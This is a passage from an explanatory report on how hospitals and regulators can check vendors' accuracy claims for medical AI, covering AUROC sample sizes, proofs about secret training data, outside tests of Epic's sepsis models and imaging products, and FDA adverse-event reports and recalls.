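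- Rejection doesn't show that a model would fail. The early algorithms could reject over a minuscule shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives versions that must accept small ones.

The algorithm also needs labelled cases from P, so the vendor would have to run it or give those cases to an auditor.

### How many outcomes a test needs

A hospital with data on its own patients' outcomes can measure a model's accuracy directly, without judging whether those patients resemble the training data. This is the strongest technical argument for testing by the deployer, though getting enough outcomes is difficult.

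Suppose a vendor advertises an AUROC of 0.80, and a hospital tests the model on 50 patients who turned out to be ill and 700 who didn't. Even if the model is exactly as good as advertised, the hospital's result will differ somewhat from 0.80 by chance. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published the usual formula for the size of this error in 1982. For a true AUROC of A, with m ill and n well patients, the standard error is the square root of

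[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(B − A²) + (n − 1)(C − A²)] / (mn)

Here B is the chance that two random ill patients both score above one random well patient, and C is the chance that one random ill patient scores above two random well ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as B = A / (2 − A) and C = 2A² / (1 + A). With A = 0.80, B is about 0.667 and C about 0.711. The numerator is 0.16 + 1.31 + 49.71, or about 51.2. Dividing this by 35,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.038.

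About 95% of results should fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so a hospital where the model works as advertised will usually measure an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.87. If the true AUROC at the hospital is only 0.63, the chance of a result below that range is about 98%. If it is 0.77, the chance is only about one in eight. A small local test can therefore detect a model that has failed badly but will usually miss one that is slightly worse than advertised.

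To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller fall, the hospital needs a standard error of about 0.03 / 2.8, or 0.011. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, to limit false alarms, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the test needs about 640 ill patients and 9,000 well ones if the mix of patients stays the same. A hospital with 50 ill patients a year would need nearly 13 years to collect enough cases.

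Most of the error comes from having so few ill patients. Doubling the number of well patients to 1,400 leaves the standard error at 0.038, while doubling the number of ill ones to 100 cuts it to 0.027. If confirming diagnoses is expensive, the hospital can save money by checking only a random sample of the well patients. A test with about 850 ill patients and as many well ones would detect the fall to 0.77 as reliably as the larger test, with less than a fifth as many diagnoses to confirm, but collecting the ill patients would take even longer.

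These calculations treat the vendor's 0.80 as exact. If the vendor measured it on 200 ill and 2,800 well patients, the standard error of that figure is 0.019, which exceeds the 0.011 the comparison allows. The hospital then could not reliably show that the model had fallen by 0.03 from its true performance on P, however much local data it collected. The hospital could still show that the model's AUROC was below 0.80, which is enough if the contract promises 0.80.

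Subgroups are harder to check because they contain fewer patients. If a fifth of the hospital's patients are over 80, the test includes 10 ill patients and 140 well ones in that group. The standard error of their AUROC is 0.086, so even a model that works as advertised could score anywhere from 0.63 to 0.97. If the true AUROC for these patients is 0.63, the hospital has only about an even chance of noticing. To measure this group as precisely as it first measured everyone, it would need 250 ill patients overall. Checking many groups also makes false alarms more likely. A hospital that tests ten unaffected groups at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

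Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful. Suppose a bank makes 250 loans a month, one borrower in 15 defaults within a year, and the model's performance drops sharply on 1 January. By the end of March, the bank has lent to 50 people who will default, but it can't identify them all until the end of the following March. By then it has made another 3,000 loans with the faulty model. Detecting a smaller drop in performance, from 0.80 to 0.77, would take more than four years, and the economy may well have changed again by then.

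A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so its test covers only applicants the model approved. Evidence from inputs is most useful when outcomes are missing like this. It can give the bank a reason to lend more cautiously until more outcomes come in, though it can't certify the model.

### Checking training data that stays secret

For deployers with few outcomes, then, P still matters, and cryptographers have found several ways to prove facts about data without revealing the data.

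*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) describes ways for a vendor to prove, for example, what share of its training X-rays came from women. One method splits every record between two servers run by separate companies. To share an age of 63, the vendor might send 700,012 to one server and 300,051 to the other. These add up to 1,000,063, and the servers agree to ignore whole millions, which leaves 63. Neither number alone reveals anything about the age. Each server can add up its shares for all the patients, and the two totals combined give the sum of the ages without either server seeing any patient's age. The servers then train the model on the same shares, so the vendor can't prove a fact about one dataset and train on another.

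This assumes that the two companies don't collude, and it is slow. Duddu and colleagues also tried a faster method, in which the customer trains many models on data with different mixes of patients and learns to recognise the mix from a model's internal numbers. This method makes too many mistakes to rely on alone, so they suggest using it first and keeping the slower one for appeals or spot checks. The faster method also requires the customer to have data from the vendor's population, and a hospital with such data could run a two-sample test instead.

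*Zero-knowledge proofs* allow a more general check. They let one party prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. In the system described in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the vendor publishes *hashes* of its data and model, short codes that would change if either file changed, and then proves that it trained the model on those data. An auditor can then choose almost any calculation on the data and model, and receives only the answer and a proof that it is right. In principle, the calculation could be a two-sample test comparing the training data with a hospital's patients, which would answer the first question without showing P to anyone.

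The vendor still has to reveal the model's general design. More seriously, the proof covers only what the vendor did with its records, not whether the records are true, so it will still be valid if someone entered the wrong diagnoses.

Proving that training happened as claimed also takes a lot of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a fairly small image model. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than three months. Simpler models are likely to need less computation, and *ZKBoost* (2026) develops proofs for XGBoost, a decision-tree method popular for tabular data such as loan records.

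Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by having the vendor prove a language model's test score instead. The vendor first commits to a secret model and the auditor then picks the test cases, so the vendor can't tune the model to the test. The main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and the auditor could check a proof in under half a second. These times are for components of the system, on short texts.

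This method answers the second question rather than the first. The auditor could use a hospital's own labelled cases. The model stays secret, but the vendor sees the test cases, so the hospital would have to remove anything that identified a patient and would need new cases for the next test.

In September, Liu and Sharma (2026) introduced *training witnesses*, which give up some mathematical certainty to make proofs about training practical. While the model trains, a program records a fingerprint of the model before and after every step, along with a hash of the data used in that step. It also replays a random 1% of the steps to check that they produce the recorded result. If a vendor inserted 300 false steps, the replays alone would catch at least one about 95% of the time.

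An outsider can use the finished record to check whether a particular example was in the training data. In tests on language models with up to 2 billion parameters, keeping the record made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. The outsider needs the model's starting state, and can get the full set of checks only if the vendor also gives them access to the model and its training data. The practical version gives weaker assurance than a zero-knowledge proof because it assumes that the vendor can't tamper with the disguised program that signs the record, even though that program runs on the vendor's own computers.

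A witness would help an auditor check whether the training data resemble a hospital's patients, though it doesn't measure the resemblance itself. If a vendor trained on one dataset and showed the auditor another with plenty of elderly patients, the witness would expose the substitution. It could also show that the vendor hadn't trained on the test cases behind its advertised score.

Other tools mainly link a claim to a specific file. *PAL\*M* (2026) uses secure hardware to certify how a large generative model and its data were processed. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose, but have not yet tested, a system in which vendors sign statements about a model's data and code so that customers can check exactly which file each statement describes. A signature would stop a vendor from quietly reusing last year's statement for this year's model, but the vendor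 could still sign a false statement.

None of these methods helps a customer who doesn't know what to ask. The blood-test start-up could have proved that half its samples came from healthy people. To find the flaw, a clinic would have had to ask for the ages of the healthy and ill people separately.

### Two rivals and a referee

A hospital with few outcomes could also get help from parties with more data or computing power, if it could tell when they were lying. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies the case where two such parties compete and at least one is honest. The hospital, as referee, wants to choose the better of two models, and each vendor might argue for its own.

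In the simplest version, the hospital picks a random set of cases and asks both advocates for the correct diagnosis and each model's answer. If they agree on everything, the hospital accepts the answers, since one advocate is honest. If they disagree, the hospital checks one disputed answer, perhaps by paying for a biopsy. The advocate who got it wrong has lied, so the hospital uses the other advocate's answers for the rest.

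To measure a model's error to within 2 percentage points with help from only one untrusted party, an earlier method needs that party to label roughly 2,500 cases and the hospital to secretly label another 50 as a check. With two rival parties, the hospital has to check only one case.

The protocol proves which model is better, within a chosen tolerance, but not that either is good enough to use. The most demanding kind of guarantee requires the chosen model's error to be within, say, 10% of the better model's error, even when both are tiny. The advocates' work can then grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and Canetti and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable in general.

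The assumption of one honest party is plausible when two vendors want the same contract, since each gains by exposing the other. The theory's other assumptions fit medicine less well. The protocol treats every wrong answer as a lie, but honest specialists often disagree about a diagnosis, and an honest vendor could lose because of one mistaken label. The vendors would also need to find out what was wrong with the hospital's patients, which usually requires access to their records. And if both vendors' models were trained on similar data, they might give the same wrong answers, leaving the hospital with no dispute to check.

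## How vendors' figures compare with outside tests in hospitals

Hospitals have checked some vendors' claims by testing the models on their own patients. The largest group of these tests covers the prediction models that Epic supplies with its electronic health records. These models estimate, for example, a patient's risk of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or of missing an appointment. Epic trains each model on data from a few hospitals and reports the model's AUROC to customers.

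The FDA doesn't regulate many tools of this kind as medical devices. Since 2016, US law has exempted software that advises health professionals if it meets certain conditions, including that the professional can review the basis for the advice. The FDA said in 2022 guidance that sepsis alarms don't qualify, but it didn't authorise an AI tool for sepsis until April 2024. By then, hundreds of hospitals had been using Epic's for years. Any outside check of Epic's figures therefore had to come from its customers.

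### Twenty-two studies of Epic's models

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. It averaged the results for each model that had at least two studies.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside average | Lowest and highest outside results |
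|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 and 0.72 |
| Death in the coming year (end-of-life index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 and 0.82 |
| A missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 and 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 and 0.76 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 and 0.85 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) | |

Epic's figure is higher in every row. The first three models performed well below Epic's figures, but in the last three rows the difference is 0.03 or less.

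Patel and colleagues write that Epic's 95% confidence intervals don't overlap with theirs for sepsis, end of life and readmission. This is right for sepsis and end of life, but for readmission the printed intervals meet at 0.73 (theirs is 0.68 to 0.73 and Epic's is 0.73 to 0.74). They may not overlap before rounding, but the paper gives only two decimal places.

The readmission average also mixes very different patients. The lowest result, 0.51, comes from 467 people receiving antibiotics at home. One other result comes from a Swiss hospital and another from cancer patients in Pennsylvania. Most American hospitals would use the model on general inpatients, and the four US results for that group range from 0.71 to 0.76, consistent with Epic's claim of 0.73.

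The end-of-life average has a similar problem. It combines results for 215,731 older adults, among whom the model scored 0.82, with two studies of about 1,000 cancer patients each, where it scored 0.73 and 0.71. The 0.82 is probably the fairest figure to compare with Epic's 0.89, and the difference between them is about half the gap in the table.

### Why one model scores differently at different hospitals

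For each model they averaged, Patel and colleagues estimate that at least 93% of the variation among results reflects real differences between the studies, not chance, so a hospital can learn little from an average about what to expect. The confidence interval for the sepsis average is 0.61 to 0.70, but five of the eleven results behind it fall outside that range. A rough calculation from their spread suggests that a twelfth hospital could get anything from about 0.50 to 0.79. Even this range may be too precise, because nine of the results come from a single study and the other two from overlapping groups of patients at the University of Michigan.

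That single study is also useful because the same researchers tested the same model at nine hospitals in one network. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Its AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did.

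A higher rate of disease doesn't lower AUROC by itself, as the earlier example of two hospitals showed. But hospitals with a lot of sepsis also tend to have patients who all look ill, and these are harder to tell apart. Suppose a model predicts every patient's risk correctly at two hospitals. At one, half the patients have a 1% risk of sepsis and half have a 20% risk, and the AUROC is 0.75 (counting ties as half). At the other, half have a 15% risk and half have a 20% risk, and the AUROC is only 0.54.

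In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that the performance of a newer version of Epic's sepsis model varied by department within one Boston hospital system that was testing it. For sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to patients in intensive care being more uniformly ill. A vendor that tests mostly in emergency departments could therefore report an accurate figure that overstates how well the model performs in intensive care.

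### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on about 38,500 stays at their own hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

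Epic replied that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" set-up and skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team willing to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. The threshold affects the number of false alarms, but it can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on any threshold. If Dutta and colleagues are right that the first version's coefficients were fixed, there was little to tune besides the threshold.

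Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly and whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is a real benefit, but the model flagged 6,971 stays to find them, or about 38 for each patient.

The company also rejected the charge of secrecy, telling Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators could see the model's full formula and that customers could read its accuracy figures on a company website. This answers the complaint for customers, but not for outside researchers or patients.

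The researchers and Epic also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician stepped in, for example by ordering antibiotics. His team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies. He said Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", but he thought its definition was imprecise and of little use to a hospital.

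### How timing changes the score

A later Michigan study shows how much the timing can matter. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the original model three ways on the same 77,582 hospital stays:

| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
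| Only those before staff ordered tests or treatment for possible sepsis | 0.47 |

The first result is better than anything Epic claimed, and the last is slightly worse than guessing. The model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so when a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the patient's score would rise. If the patient later met the formal criteria, the high score would count as a correct prediction, even though the doctor had already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

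Part of the decline occurs because any model has less information early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third tests, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall for Epic's model suggests that it relied partly on what doctors already suspected.

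An alarm with a poor AUROC may still help patients. Epic (2021) cited an independent study in which its sepsis warning system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes. An alarm can help by prompting a busy doctor to act on a suspicion, which an AUROC doesn't measure. The benefit may not carry over to a hospital where alerts come later or more often.

### The redesigned sepsis model

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that the company also switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of infection and of failing organs. Epic said Sepsis-3 hadn't existed when it developed the first model. Hospitals could train the new model on data from their own past patients before using it.

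Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Each site had first tuned the model on its own data. The last row of this table is calculated from their figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
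| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of the cases tested | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share caught if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Epic had told the researchers in a video call that its own tests gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. One site scored just below that range, one within it and two above it. The new model beat the old one at all four sites. These results are good evidence that a vendor's model can perform as claimed at outside hospitals, at least after local tuning. Dutta and colleagues, who give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88, measured 0.89 in Boston after training the model on about 250,000 local encounters.

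Tuning changes what the claim means, though, because it adds the hospital's own past patients to the training data, which brings P closer to Q. The four sites were in effect running four different models with the same design, and Wong and colleagues note that they can't say how the untuned version would have performed.

The hospitals also needed different alarm thresholds. The threshold score that caught 60% of the cases tested was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients. A hospital therefore needs data on its own patients' outcomes to set the threshold, even if the vendor's AUROC is correct.

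### The patients left out of the test

The last two rows of the table show how an operating envelope can affect a result. Epic recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if routine blood count results aren't back, because the scores vary too much without them. Wong and colleagues followed this rule, so they left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count.

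The rule is medically sensible, and the researchers report its effect openly. It removed nearly a third of Michigan's sepsis cases but only a tenth of Emory's, probably because some hospitals draw and process blood faster than others. The model could not have flagged the excluded patients in time. If they count as missed, a sensitivity of 60% among the 69.9% of Michigan's cases that remained falls to about 42% (0.6 × 69.9%) across all cases.

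Both figures are correct. The 60% measures the model's performance inside its envelope, while the 42% is closer to what a nurse in Michigan's emergency department would see. A hospital could raise the 42% by getting blood counts back sooner, without changing the model.

### One score per patient or one per alert

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new model without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three Tufts hospitals around Boston. Its AUROC by the usual method was 0.86, within Epic's range. Local tuning may therefore not be necessary to reach the advertised figure, though one hospital system is limited evidence.

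The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but the usual evaluation method uses only each patient's highest score in some period. This can overstate a model's accuracy if ill patients are scored more often than well ones. Suppose a model produces random numbers, eight for each ill patient and two for each well patient. In any pair of one ill and one well patient, the ill patient has an 80% chance of having the highest of the ten scores, so the AUROC is 0.80 even though the scores are random.

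Real scores for the same patient are similar, so the true effect is smaller. But at Tufts, half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm. The method also did not count false alarms that came more than eight hours before a patient developed sepsis.

Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked every hour whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. By this measure, the AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. They then simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alarm, as many hospitals do to spare their staff. Muting could suppress a true alert that followed a false one, and the AUROC fell to 0.53.

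Other hospitals got better results from similar hour-by-hour methods. Wong and colleagues found an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 4 or 12 hours. Their sites had tuned the model, and they averaged the scores differently, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. A vendor and a hospital can report AUROCs that differ by more than 0.2 for the same model and the same patients.

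Epic has made a reasonable objection to the review by Patel and colleagues. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that most of the studies covered first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate and customise its tools locally. The results for the new sepsis model support this objection. But in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model, according to Wong and colleagues, so the older results still matter to many patients. The new model's success also isn't evidence about Epic's other products.

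### Three causes of a gap

An outside test can give a worse result than the vendor's for three main reasons. The hospital's patients may differ from those in the vendor's data (distribution shift). The hospital may define the outcome differently. Or the vendor's test may have overstated the model's performance, for example because it counted scores that came too late to help, or because the vendor tried many versions of the model and reported the best result.

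Shift is the usual explanation, but many studies can't distinguish it from the other two. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the original sepsis model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). Within a six-hour window, it caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black, and the researchers think racial differences from Epic's patients probably contributed to the poor result. But they also used the Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic hadn't used to build that model, so they can't tell from their data how much either difference mattered.

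The 2021 Michigan test has the same limitation, since the patients, the definition of sepsis and the timing all differed from Epic's. So do the averages that Patel and colleagues calculated. To isolate one cause, researchers have to hold the others fixed, and a few studies of Epic's models come close:

- **Definition.** Dutta and colleagues scored the new model on the same 198,494 encounters under three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. Nothing else changed, so a gap of 0.09 can come from the definition alone.
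- **Timing.** The three results from Kamran and colleagues use the same model, patients and definition. Choosing which scores to count moved the AUROC by 0.40, about twice the gap between Epic's highest claim and the 2021 Michigan result.
- **Patients.** The study of nine hospitals used one model and one research team, and the AUROC still varied by 0.18. This is the clearest sign of distribution shift, although differences in how quickly staff order tests could also have contributed.

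None of these studies shows how optimistic Epic's original test was. To find out, someone would have to repeat the test on Epic's own data, using the hospital's definition and counting only early scores. If the AUROC fell from about 0.80 to about 0.63, the gap would come from the testing method. If it stayed near 0.80, differences between Michigan's patients and Epic's would be the more likely cause. Only Epic or an auditor with access to its data could run this test.

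A hospital with its own test results can decide whether to switch on an alarm without knowing why those results differ from the vendor's. The reason matters more for what to do next. If the cause is a distribution shift, retraining on local patients may fix it. If the cause is a disagreement about definitions, the doctors need to decide what they want the alarm to warn them about. If the vendor's test was too generous, the hospital should be more sceptical of that vendor's other figures.

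### Imaging products tested side by side

AI that reads medical images is easier for researchers to test. They can give several companies' products the same images and score them against the same answers, so differences between the products' results can't come from differences in the patients or in how the condition is defined.

In 2021, Aaron Lee and colleagues published an outside test in *Diabetes Care* of seven programs that look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The programs read 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. The weakest program missed about half of the patients who needed a specialist's attention, and the strongest missed about one in seven (sensitivities of 51% and 86%). On a set of images that experts had graded again, two programs were more sensitive than the veterans' usual human graders, and a third did about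 as well.

The programs had to read every image regardless of quality. That is probably a harsher test than many vendors run, since a clinic can often retake a blurred photograph. Lee and colleagues also anonymized each company's results, so a clinic can't compare a product's result with the vendor's figures.

A larger English study, published by Alicja Rudnicka and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, had more encouraging results. It tested eight programs on about 1.2 million images from some 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. Every program detected more than 95% of cases of the most advanced disease. Sensitivity varied more between programs for all disease that might need treatment, from about 84% to 99%.

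Project AIR, a Dutch programme for testing commercial radiology software, publishes results by product name. In *Radiology* in 2024, Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues described the project's tests of nine products on images from seven hospitals. Seven of the products looked for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, on chest X-rays from 386 patients. A chest radiologist determined the right answers from CT scans, which show nodules much more clearly. On a subset of the X-rays, 17 human readers had an average AUROC of 0.81. Four products did better, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.93, and the other three showed no clear difference from the readers.

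The remaining two products estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, which doctors use to investigate growth problems. Their typical errors were 0.57 and 0.63 years, compared with 0.68 years for human readers, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This test would have given good support to a vendor's claim that its bone-age software was about as accurate as a doctor.

Breast screening allows a more direct comparison with a vendor's own figure. Lunit, a South Korean company, helped test its mammography software on images from South Korea, the United States and Britain, and the software's AUROC was 0.959 in the resulting 2020 paper. The same year, Mattie Salim and colleagues at Sweden's Karolinska Institute tested three commercial programs on images from 8,805 Swedish women, 739 of whom had breast cancer. Lunit's program scored 0.956, almost the same as in the company's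 test, which included no Swedish images. The other two scored 0.922 and 0.920. When the cutoffs were set to match the false-alarm rate of the radiologists who first read the images, Lunit's program found 82% of the cancers and the others each found 67%.

One weakness of all these studies is that vendors could decline to take part. Lee and colleagues invited 23 companies, and five took part. The London researchers invited 25, of which eight took part, and Project AIR tested nine of 17 eligible products. Some companies may have refused for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of staff. But those that expected to do badly had the most reason to refuse, so the tested products are probably better than the market as a whole.

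## What postmarket surveillance of medical devices detects

*Postmarket surveillance* is the collection and study of a device's performance and failures after it goes on sale. The FDA requires it for medical devices sold in the United States, so a vendor can't opt out of it the way it can decline to take part in an outside study. If surveillance could detect a device working outside its operating envelope, a small hospital could rely on warnings from elsewhere and do less testing of its own.

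### How a report reaches the FDA

Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", such as hospitals and nursing homes, must report certain events. A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. A hospital must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. It doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. Individual doctors and patients can report events too, but don't have to.

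The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Each entry contains the device's name, the type of event (death, injury or malfunction) and a written account. Most reports come from manufacturers, which investigate their own products.

A *recall* usually starts with the manufacturer too. No set number of reports triggers one. A company recalls a device when it or the FDA concludes that the device is defective or a risk to health. Recalls include corrections as well as removals, so a software patch or a new warning on the label can be a recall. The FDA can order one if there is a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death, but it rarely has to, because companies nearly always act first.

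The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a device already on sale. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows this for a moderate- or high-risk device if its failure would probably have serious health consequences, doctors will use it widely in children, it stays in the body for more than a year, or it keeps people alive outside a hospital. The manufacturer proposes the study plan, and the FDA approves it. A study at several hospitals could measure how a model performs on patients unlike those in the vendor's data. But the FDA needs a reason to order a study, and it is supposed to find that reason in the reports.

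### Why a wrong prediction seldom looks like a malfunction

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease when the patient turns out to be well. This case alone can't show whether the device malfunctioned, because one in five patients correctly given an 80% risk will be well. If the device gave the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 were ill, something would clearly be wrong. But a MAUDE report describes a single event, so it can't record this kind of failure.

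A fall in performance caused by distribution shift is equally hard to report. Suppose a device is labeled with a sensitivity of 80%, but its sensitivity at one hospital is only 60%. If the hospital has 50 patients with the disease each year, the device misses 20 of them instead of 10. The device is expected to miss one patient in five, so each of the 20 looks like an ordinary miss. To notice the extra ten, the hospital has to do a local validation, counting all its patients with the disease and how many of them the device flagged. The reporting system can pass on the result but can't replace the validation.

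Some failures go unreported. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that doctors find useless and ignore. The doctors wouldn't consider this a malfunction, so neither the vendor nor the FDA would hear about it. Reporting duties also don't cover software that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device, which for years included hospital sepsis alarms.

Hospitals often don't know whether an AI tool has made a mistake. In 2026, ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates safety problems in healthcare, surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% hadn't, and 35% weren't sure. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample was small, and the percentages don't describe medical devices in particular, because the tool people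 encountered most often was software that drafts notes from consultations.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. Two product types accounted for 594 of the reports (63%): a laboratory machine that identifies microbes (319) and a home blood glucose meter with a phone app (275). The article says that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in its own table the four product types with the most reports account for only 82%.

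Manufacturers and others classed 91% of the events as malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI. Many were ordinary equipment problems or user mistakes, such as putting an expired cartridge of test strips in a glucose meter. The database recorded two deaths, both of people who used the glucose meter, but neither report attributed the death to the device.

One report did involve a wrong diagnosis. A patient with a negative result from HeartFlow, a product that assesses blood flow in the heart's arteries, later developed serious chest pain. A CT scan showed that the result had been a false negative, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. HeartFlow investigated and concluded that one of its analysts, not the software, was at fault. That may well be right, but Babic and colleagues point out that reporting has very little oversight, so regulators and researchers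 mostly have to take such accounts at face value.

The reports also lack details that would help anyone spot a shift. Locations and dates would show whether a device began failing at one kind of hospital or after a certain month. All 943 reports lacked the event's location, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general.

The study can't show how safe the devices are, because MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each one. Fifty reports could come from an unsafe device, a widely used one or an unusually conscientious manufacturer. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* has the same problem. It found reported adverse events for 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. The difference may mean that AI devices are safer or that their failures are harder to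 see.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which customers use it. These reports would give the FDA information about distribution shift that it doesn't now collect, but they would cover only the changes the manufacturer knows about.

### Recalls and missing validation

Recalls catch more wrong outputs than the adverse event reports might suggest. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, and 109 of the recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, known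 as *510(k)*. This route requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and usually doesn't require a trial on patients.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. Devices made by publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch early, though they can't test this with their data.

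A second study found a weaker link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. The raw figures look much like those of Lee and colleagues:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
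| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Most of the gap disappeared once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if that information was missing. The ranges around these estimates overlap heavily. The estimated rate of recall was 39% higher when the information was missing, but the 95% interval runs from 16% lower to 252% higher.

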